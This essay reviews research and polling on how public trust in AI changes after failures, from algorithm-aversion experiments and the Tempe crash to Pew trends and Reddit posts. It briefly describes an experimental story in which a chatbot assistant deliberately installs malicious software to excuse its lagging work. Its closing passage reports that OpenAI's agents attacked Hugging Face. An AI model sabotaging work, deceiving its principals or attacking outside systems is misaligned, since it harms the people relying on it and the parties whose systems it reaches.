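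The index measures how much a company publishes, not whether its models are safe or its statements are true. A company can therefore score high while hiding a serious fault. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, that submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from what they could find. All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about how their models affected society once people were using them, the information that would reveal most failures.

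## What experiments show about people's reactions to AI failures

Psychologists and economists use experiments to study how people react to AI failures. Typically they pick some participants at random to read about or watch a failure, show the rest something different, and compare the two groups' opinions. In these experiments, people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and one AI system's failure can make them doubt other AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from participants' reactions to short written stories, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change in opinion than to its size or duration.

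### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the first of these reactions in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants earned more for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could rely on either a statistical model or a person. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes. They were then less likely to choose it than participants who had not watched, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

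"Algorithm aversion" originally referred to a narrower finding than the general dislike of machines that many people use it to mean. In their review of this research, *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) note that people had no clear preference between an algorithm and a human adviser until they knew how each performed. After bad advice, they turned away from the algorithm more than from the human.

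People often start out preferring the algorithm. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people making numerical estimates gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Other experiments that Longoni and colleagues review found the same preference when a task seemed objective or people worried about unfair treatment, and the opposite when a task seemed to depend on taste or personal circumstances. These results are compatible with Dietvorst's because they mostly describe trust before a visible mistake, while his describe trust after one.

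People who use an AI system repeatedly may react less sharply to its failures. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between the tasks, and participants kept estimating it. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence.

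Suppose a user is as confident in an AI as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right, and they then see it get only four of the next ten right. The combined record is 12 out of 20, so the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy should fall from 80% to 60%. A user who reacts half as strongly will lower it only to 70%.

The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. Biswas and his co-authors measured participants' confidence, while Dietvorst's participants had to choose between a model and a person. When two options seem nearly equal, a small loss of confidence is enough to change the choice.

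Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A chatbot that is bad at grammar may therefore lose some trust as a travel planner, even if it plans trips well.

### Spillover from one AI system to others

An AI failure may also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it, an effect known as spillover. If so, a careless company can harm its careful competitors. Longoni and colleagues tested for spillover in 13 experiments on government AI with 3,724 participants.

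One experiment was based on the Arkansas home-care algorithm. Half of the 205 participants read a news article in which an algorithm cut a disabled woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32. The other half read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Participants then rated how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Other experiments in the series had the same design.

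| Government task | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care hours | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks | 202, with technology backgrounds | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits | 201, parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
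| Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Child abuse monitoring | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. If d is 0.35, then about 60% of the time, a random participant who read about an algorithm will give a higher rating than one who read about a person, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If d is 0.99, this rises to about 76%. Most of the effects are therefore real but moderate, and the groups' ratings overlap substantially.

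Participants who read about a faulty algorithm also said they would be less likely to apply for benefits in their own state if it used one. For disability benefits, on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", they averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for those who read about a person making the errors. Both groups still leaned towards applying, understandably, since they were imagining that they needed the money. The effect on trust was larger. After reading about the failure in child abuse monitoring, participants rated their trust in another police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

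A serious gap in these experiments is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that read about none, nobody can tell how much of the 5.32 came from the article, because participants may already have expected algorithms to get benefits wrong. In several experiments, the researchers tried to address this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. But that figure did not separate algorithms' errors from people's, so participants could still have blamed algorithms for most of the errors.

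The comparison is also slightly unnatural, since it is hard to imagine one employee calculating benefits for a whole state. A reader might reasonably see that employee's mistakes as a personal failing, but see a faulty system as a sign of how governments buy software.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, supplied the missing comparison by including stories in which nothing went wrong. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and got on with its work. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, from 1 to 7.

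The researchers repeated the experiment with 684 people. This time they gave the assistant a name, Ezal, asked about all AIs or all humans instead of all assistants, and had every participant rate both groups.

| Group rated | Average after the harmless story | Average after the sabotage story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
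| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One chatbot's sabotage clearly damaged the reputation of chatbots, and Ezal's damaged that of AIs in general. But in the first experiment, a human assistant's sabotage also hurt the reputation of other human assistants, and the gap between the two effects (1.19 and 0.82) could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Only the Ezal experiment found damage that spread among AIs but not among humans. That difference accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings not explained by the experiment's other factors.

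"Double standard" fairly describes how the ratings moved, but it could mislead readers about where they ended up. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). People already know that some humans are wicked, so they learn little from one more example. Because the researchers changed three things at once, it is unclear which one stopped the spread among humans. The most likely is the change from assistants to all humans, since few people would condemn humanity because of one bad colleague.

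### Why one AI might count against another

Longoni and colleagues think people generalize from one AI system's failure to others because they see AI systems as more alike than people are. Psychologists have long known that people notice differences within their own group but tend to see outsiders as all the same. Participants did regard algorithms as outsiders. They also rated algorithms doing government work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people doing it (4.46). In the unemployment benefits experiment, these ratings accounted statistically for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference between algorithms and people. The order of the questions weakens this evidence, because participants gave their opinion of the second algorithm before rating how similar algorithms were, and may have chosen ratings that fit that opinion.

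A further experiment with 403 participants tested the idea more directly by telling some of them that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated another algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who were not told this. Their rating was no longer clearly different from the rating of another person. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain the lower rating. Still, the wording came close to telling participants what to conclude, and a real agency would have to persuade a public that had heard the opposite.

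Participants who scored well on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalised from the failure as much as those who scored badly. Participants who felt uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) offers another explanation. In its four experiments, people also generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. An earlier experiment cited by Longoni and colleagues fits this explanation, since people did not turn away from an algorithm any more than from a human when the algorithm could learn. Both explanations may be right, but they suggest different remedies. If people think all AI systems are alike, a careful company should explain how its system differs. If they think AI never learns, the company whose system failed should show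 that it has fixed the fault.

Distrust can reasonably spread from one chatbot to another because many run on the same few foundation models, and a weakness in one model can appear in every product built on it. Longoni and colleagues call such spillover between government systems overgeneralising because government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so a fault in Michigan's system is poor evidence about Ohio's.

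Human oversight also removed the effect. In an experiment with 304 participants, one group read about a faulty algorithm for disability benefits and rated the chance of errors by another algorithm at 5.39 on average. A second group read about the same faulty algorithm but learned that the other one would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. Their average was 4.30. A third group read about a person's mistakes and rated the chance of errors by another person at 4.60, which was not clearly different from the second group's rating. The second group did not know whether the person making the decision would have the time or authority to catch a mistake. Their answers fit Green's warning that human oversight can make a doubtful algorithm look legitimate.

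### When the expert fails and the AI does not

Two experiments in 2026 found that a mistake does not lower trust in everyone involved. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and then either an AI assistant flagged the mistake automatically, the adviser asked the assistant to check, or the adviser found the mistake in a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

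The adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. Participants trusted an AI that had corrected the mistake no more than one that had found nothing to correct.

The same group repeated the study with 166 people who watched a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. Across both studies, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found that an expert's error lowered all eight ratings of the expert. Ratings of integrity and benevolence fell along with expertise, even though the error was a slip that the expert corrected. This is further evidence that people do not separate competence from integrity when they judge a failure.

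These results narrow the claim about spillover, because they show that a human's failure need not reduce trust in the AI working alongside. They do not contradict the experiments on faulty algorithms, since the AI in both studies was always right. For the same reason, they do not show whether an AI's failure would reduce trust in the human, which would be more useful for a hospital to know. The researchers also did not test whether trust fell significantly more for the expert than for the AI.

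Research on blame is also divided. Longoni and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, and thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm. Manoli and colleagues cite others in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for an accident, or blamed a company more than its service robot. A company that blames its algorithm for a failure may therefore be judged less harshly or more harshly for it.

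### Mistakes that no person would make

How much trust people lose after a failure also depends on what they expected. An early version of ChatGPT could pass a business school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they would judge a person, so they see failure on an easy task as a strong sign of low ability.

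One experiment used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average human participant solved 67%, but ChatGPT was about as likely to fail a problem that people found easy as one they found hard. Other participants, who earned money for accurate predictions, guessed whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, then learned how it had done on a different problem and guessed again. They expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems that people find hard, and they lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Adjusting their guesses this way would have been sensible for a human, but it made their predictions about ChatGPT worse.

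Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of Dewey's real mistakes. All the answers were useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. In the researchers' example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, which is at least related to the question, or advice on brands of baby food.

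Trust in the chatbot, Dewey, fell 75% more among parents who saw odder mistakes than among the other parents. When offered a link to either Dewey or a set of parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the second. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) went on to use it, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15). With so few users, the true difference in use could easily be much smaller or larger. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who gave up on it were probably making a mistake.

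The finding is awkward for marketing because companies often advertise AI by comparing it with a skilled person, as DoNotPay did with its "robot lawyer". The comparison encourages customers to assume that the product also has the person's ordinary abilities. George McGee thought of Tesla's Autopilot as a "copilot", and a human copilot who could steer for hours on a highway would also notice a stop sign.

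Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of making an AI seem human. They had 117 people repeatedly assign easy and hard problems to either humans or an AI. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. Half of the participants used an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, while the rest used a "black box". By the end, 34% of those with the human-like AI chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box. A friendly persona may attract customers at first and then lead them to use the product for jobs it does badly.

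### References, warnings and displayed doubt

If inflated expectations make failures worse, telling people about a system's limits should help. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several ways of doing so on 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they found answers to nine search questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation.

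| What the researchers added to the AI's answer | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| References and links | Rose, even if the references were invalid or the links broken |
| Colours marking how certain the AI was | Fell, even when some passages were marked as highly certain |
| A high share of users who found the answer helpful, compared with a low share | Rose |
| An explanation of how AI search works | No change on average |

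The results for references and colours are discouraging for honest developers. References are supposed to let readers check a claim, but participants treated their presence as evidence in itself. Participants also trusted a system less when its developer displayed its uncertainty. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted the AI more clicked on more of its results and spent less time examining them, so false references could make readers less careful when they most need to check.

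A fall in trust is not necessarily bad, because readers should trust doubtful answers less. The experiment measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they trusted the right ones, so it cannot show whether the colours helped anyone avoid an error. Marking both certain and uncertain passages reduced trust less than marking only the uncertain ones, which suggests that participants paid some attention to what the colours meant.

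For trust crises, it matters more whether a warning reduces the loss of trust when the system later fails. Li and Aral did not test this, since nothing failed in their experiment. Older work is somewhat encouraging. According to Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, Dzindolet and others found in 2003 that people who learned about an automated aid's limits and the nature of its errors were better at avoiding relying on it too much or too little. Companies still have a commercial reason to avoid such warnings, because they lose trust immediately and benefit only if something goes wrong.

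### Apology, explanation and denial

The usual advice after a failure is to apologise. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and identifies 12 possible components, including saying sorry, accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, promising to change, offering to repair the damage, and keeping those promises. The apologies tested in experiments combine these components differently, so it is hard to tell which components work.

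Early experiments with robots found that an apology could restore some trust, but the results were mixed. In one experiment that Harland and colleagues cite, an apology made people like a robot again but did not fully restore their belief in its intelligence. That makes sense, because an apology can show concern for the user but does not make the machine better at its job. When a machine has done its job badly, people presumably also want evidence that it has been fixed.

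There is little good evidence on how explanations affect trust. Explaining how AI search works had no average effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment, but that is different from explaining why a system went wrong, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Denial is riskier because evidence of guilt may emerge later. In the job interview experiment by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), apology generally worked better for incompetence and denial for dishonesty. In a second experiment in the same paper, denial worked better than apology if later evidence showed that the accused was innocent, but worse if it showed that she was guilty.

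Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied how people reacted when a robot broke a promise to them during a competitive game. The robot presented this as either a mistake or a deliberate choice, and either apologised or denied responsibility. The 82 players were most likely to retaliate when the robot had acted deliberately and then denied responsibility. They had seen the robot break its promise, so they had no reason to believe the denial.

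Competence and integrity breaches therefore probably need different treatment, but denying dishonesty seems to help only while people don't know the truth. That makes denial a poor strategy for a company, because a video or an internal email may emerge later, as Cruise discovered. It is also unclear how far these results apply to companies, because in most of the experiments the apology came from the accused person or the machine itself. After a real AI failure, it usually comes from an executive, whom the public may suspect of protecting the share price.

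### How far to trust the experiments

Most participants in these studies were Americans who were paid small amounts through online platforms. Many of the participants in Longoni's studies earned 35 cents. They read a few paragraphs about strangers and answered questions immediately, and their answers did not affect their own benefits, health or safety. Some of the samples matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, but people who take surveys for money may still differ from the rest of the public, for example by being more comfortable with computers.

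The stories were also clearer than real life because they presented the algorithm's failure as fact, often confirmed by an official review. The public seldom has such certainty in the first weeks of a crisis, when the company may be blaming its users, as Microsoft did at first over Tay. Longoni and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would happen if it were unclear whether the algorithm had made a mistake.

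These weaknesses may bias the results in different directions. Participants have to concentrate on a failure they might otherwise have scrolled past, and are then asked about a nearly identical system, so experiments may exaggerate the effect on casual news readers. They may also understate the effect on the people harmed, because spending five minutes reading about an invented overpayment does not feel like receiving a demand for thousands of dollars, as Robodebt claimants did.

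Stated opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the Dewey experiment, nearly half of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes asked for the link to the chatbot, but only about one in fifteen of those could have gone on to use it. Studies that observed behaviour are therefore especially valuable. Biswas and colleagues cite another, by Richardson and others, in which people used several algorithms for different predictions. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. This supports the main finding from the written scenarios, that distrust can spread.

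How long the lower ratings last is much less certain. Manoli and colleagues suggest questioning participants again after weeks or months, which their own experiments did not do. A drop measured five minutes after a story could fade by the next day, or it could become lasting as similar stories accumulate. Surveys that repeat the same questions before and after real accidents are better suited to measuring this.

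## What surveys show about public trust before and after failures

American drivers became more afraid of self-driving cars after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and most were still afraid a year later. The crash is one of the few AI failures with polls from both before and after, because pollsters had asked the same question a few months earlier. Concern about AI in general has also grown since 2021. Almost all of that growth came within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and no survey ties it to a particular failure.

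### The Tempe crash as a natural experiment

About two weeks before the crash, researchers opened an online survey of American adults' views on automated vehicles. The survey ran until 30 April and collected 1,409 responses. In *Automated Vehicle Failure*, Borowsky, Petzoldt and colleagues used the date of each response to study what they call the "first failure effect".

Respondents could not have chosen when to answer based on a crash that had not happened yet, so the crash split them into two groups roughly at random. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment. The early group also gave their opinions without knowing a crash was coming. Researchers who start a survey after a crash have to ask people what they used to think, and someone who now distrusts the cars may wrongly remember always having distrusted them.

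The split between people who answered before the crash and those who answered after it was not fully random. People who answer a survey in its first two weeks may differ from those who answer a month later, so the researchers also adjusted for age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of travel. If responses arrived at a steady rate, only about 350 people answered before the crash, too few to detect a change of less than about six percentage points. Two weeks of answers before the crash also cannot show whether opinion was already changing.

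The American motoring organisation AAA has polled the public on self-driving cars every year since 2016, according to its *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern*. In early 2017, 78% of drivers were afraid to ride in one, the same as the year before (Fortune, 2017). That share fell to 63% by December 2017, then rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation.

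The crash therefore seems to have reversed two-thirds of the previous year's gain, though drivers were still slightly less afraid than in early 2017. Its true effect could be larger than 10 points if fear would otherwise have kept falling, or smaller if fear was unusually low in December. A Tesla Model X also crashed fatally in March 2018 with Autopilot on, so the April poll measured the reaction to both accidents.

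Much of the fear of driverless cars was unrelated to either crash. In May 2017, 56% of Americans did not want to ride in one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. Of these, 42% cited a lack of trust or a fear of giving up control, and 30% cited other safety concerns. Of all respondents, 87% wanted a rule that someone must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over, as someone did in the Uber car.

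### Which changes could be chance

Two polls can differ even if nobody has changed their mind, because each questions a different sample of people. Suppose one poll of n₁ people finds a share p₁ and another of n₂ people finds p₂. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

AAA surveyed 1,014 adults by telephone in April 2018, according to Hawkins in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. If the December poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the rise in fear is 4.0 points, and the true rise was probably between 6 and 14 points.

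Real polls are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters give some answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the population. Kelley Blue Book gives a margin of 4.4 points for AAA's 2025 poll of 888 people, while the formula for a single poll gives 3.3. Widening the 2018 margin by the same proportion brings it to about 5.4 points, and a 10-point rise is still well beyond what chance would explain.

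An earlier crash may not have reduced interest in self-driving cars at all. News that a driver had died in a Tesla on Autopilot broke on 30 June 2016. In mid-July, the consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found interest in self-driving cars about three points lower than six weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016). With 1,500 people in each survey, the margin of error for the change is about 3.6 points. AlixPartners would have needed at least 2,100 people each time to tell a three-point change from chance. Awareness of the technology rose by about 10 points, which is a clear change. Many people had evidently heard the news without losing much interest in the cars.

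The reaction on Twitter in 2018 seemed much stronger. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) analysed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two March crashes. Negative tweets rose from 14% to 46% of those about self-driving technology, and from 19% to 30% of those about Uber.

The 32-point rise is a poor measure of public opinion, even though the number of tweets makes sampling error tiny. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, and a crash changes who tweets about self-driving cars as well as what they think. Sentiment analysis also scores a tweet's wording, so a plain report that a car has killed a woman can count as negative even if the person who posted it likes the technology as much as before. The AAA rise of 10 points is a better estimate of how many people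 changed their minds.

### Whether the fear lasted

| AAA poll | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| 2019 | over 70% | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

The fear did not fade quickly. More than seven in ten drivers were still afraid in the 2019 poll, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) describes a separate survey series in which attitudes also changed only marginally between 2018 and 2020.

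By 2022 the share who were afraid had dropped to 55%, but the share who would trust the car had also dropped, from 20% to 15%, because far more people were unsure. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reports that only 4% were unsure that year. In 2024 and 2025 about a quarter were. The increase may reflect a change in how AAA offered that answer, because people choose "unsure" more readily when they see it on a screen than when they have to volunteer it by telephone.

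One way to avoid this problem is to count only people who gave a definite answer. Of these, 80% were afraid in early 2017, 78% in April 2018, 79% in 2022, 88% in 2024 and 82% in 2025. On this measure, trust had not recovered by 2022. December 2017 looks like the exception. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reports that AAA found 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car that month than a year earlier. That is about 9% of American drivers, which would put trust at roughly 28% of all drivers and fear at about 69% of definite answers. The optimism of late 2017 disappeared after the crashes and had not returned by 2025, but too much else happened in those seven years to attribute all of this to the events of 2018.

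The latest accident does not explain every change in the rest of the series. Fear rose by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 polls, more than it had after Tempe, and AAA published the 2023 results months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* adds that 22% of Americans in that poll expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive unsupervised. After the Cruise crash and the company's shutdown of its driverless service, fear was 66%, no higher than before, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024).

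Some distrust of driverless cars comes from worries that a perfect safety record would not resolve. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed a 2021 survey of 4,631 adults and found that most worried about job losses from driverless cars and many thought the cars could worsen inequality, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026).

Experience may change more minds than safety statistics do. In February 2026, 71% of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, and only 5% had done so, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Of those who had, 40% were very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. The TBD National Center, a transport research centre in Texas, surveyed 8,567 adults and found that having ridden in such a car was the strongest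 predictor of comfort. Some of this gap must exist because nervous people mostly don't take a first ride. By October 2026, Broderick reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) that attitudes might be warming.

### Concern about AI in general

The non-partisan Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who are more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

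Pew's yearly figures run 37%, 38%, 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%, so almost all of the rise came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. Pew had simplified its question after 2021, but the first survey with the new wording still found 38%, so the wording did not cause the jump. The figures don't support the steady loss of trust that news stories often describe. For example, Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, takes them to mean that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it."

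Google's Bard advertisement, with its false claim about a telescope, appeared in those eight months. During the same period, millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, and prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development. Later public failures, from Gemini's Viking pictures to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, did not change the national figure by an amount Pew could detect. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between them is about 2.5 points, so the rise from 50% to 52% could be due to chance.

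The flat average hides opposite movements among younger and older people.

| Age group | More concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect AI to mean fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 52% | 64% | 71% |

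Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Jobs are a plausible reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the four age groups ranked in the same order by change in concern as by change in expected job losses. Adults under 30 had the largest increase in both, while those aged 50 to 64 had the smallest increase in expected job losses and a fall in concern. With only four groups, this could be a coincidence, but the pattern fits an explanation based on jobs better than one based on safety failures, which people of all ages read about.

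Party loyalty explains little of the concern about AI. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but by June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. Attitudes toward self-driving cars already differed between countries in July 2016, just after the Tesla news. That month, 48% of Americans and 41% of Germans were willing to try a fully self-driving car, both slightly down on the year before, compared with 81% of Chinese respondents, up from 75%. But acceptance is not always higher outside the US. YouGov's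 *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

A question about concern and excitement does not measure trust, because a person can be alarmed by what AI will do to wages and still be willing to rely on a chatbot's answer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Only about a tenth of the studies focused on trust. The review also found that people's views of AI depend on the field where it is used and on their trust in the institutions involved, so a patient who trusts her hospital may also trust its diagnostic software.

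The public seems to trust AI companies less than it trusts their products. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (August 2026) described surveys in Europe and the US in which people were wary of AI and even more distrustful of the executives promoting it. A survey that month for the broadcaster CNBC also found distrust among Americans aged 18 to 34, according to Tangermann.

### How people use what they distrust

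About half the US population remained concerned about AI, while use kept growing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users worldwide in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. By October, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, it had about 800 million, judging by OpenAI's own figures. Neither episode stopped the growth, although it might have been faster without them.

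YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the robotaxi company Waymo worsened in 2026, but the share who would consider using it rose.

Most Americans under 30 use chatbots, and 55% are more concerned than excited about AI, so at least some of them must both use it and worry about it. At least among the young, the possibility that users and worriers are different people can therefore explain only part of this contradiction.

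Part of the explanation is that many uses of AI require little trust, if trust means making yourself vulnerable. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay title loses nothing if the suggestion is bad. A passenger in a driverless car has much more to lose. People also use AI when they have little choice, such as when an employer requires it or a search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page.

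Others may think that AI is useful to them but harmful to society. An illustrator who expects image generators to lower her fees may still use one, because refusing would not keep her fees up and would leave her slower than her competitors. She could truthfully tell Pew that she is concerned, and a company could correctly count her as a satisfied customer. But the company would be wrong to conclude that she will defend it when something goes wrong.

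### Trust and distrust on Reddit

Surveys with a few fixed answers seldom show why people trust or distrust AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the reasons in 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. The researchers paid five people to label each of about 2,700 posts, then tested language models against the labels on which at least three of the five agreed. They used the best model, GPT-5.1, to label the rest.

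The study classed 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as distrust, 1% as both and 41% as neither. Trust stayed slightly more common than distrust for most of the period, with no sign of a long decline. The balance shifted around major product announcements. For example, distrust spiked around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. OpenAI's board also dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman that month, and monthly totals cannot separate the effects of the two events.

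Most posts of either kind drew on the writer's own experience of using AI. News reports, friends and online discussions played a much smaller part. This may help explain why Pew's figures barely changed after widely reported failures. A person who uses a chatbot every day has hundreds of experiences of her own to weigh against one story about someone else's.

The complaints were mostly about competence. Among posts that expressed distrust, the models found complaints of unreliability in about 88% and of dishonesty in about 28%. The 28% figure is uncertain because the models were much worse at recognising moral judgements than complaints about performance, and human readers also disagreed more about moral judgements. But unreliability was also more common than dishonesty in the posts that people labelled by hand.

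Reddit is a poor stand-in for the public. The researchers chose 39 forums devoted to AI, where enthusiasts and frequent users gather, and posts that seemed to come from ordinary members of the public expressed more distrust than trust. Mixed feelings are probably more common than 1%, because GPT-5.1 identified only 15% of the test posts that expressed both. The "trust" category was also loose. It included a post by a user who enjoyed having ChatGPT explain technical subjects as if to a medieval noble, although the post didn't show that he would rely on the explanations.

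### The "trust collapse" of November 2026

On 14 November 2026, the American news site Axios announced "AI's trust collapse". *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) describes political, safety, financial and leadership crises that converged within six weeks. The article cites no opinion poll. Its evidence is votes, share prices, scandals and security incidents, only some of which are connected to AI failures.

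The security incidents count as failures, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the tens of thousands of other cases that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating. The consequences went beyond bad publicity, since several of the states that sued OpenAI in October cited its admissions about Hugging Face. Pandey also lists warnings from AI executives and engineers that the technology could destroy humanity, which are forecasts rather than failures, though they may well frighten people.

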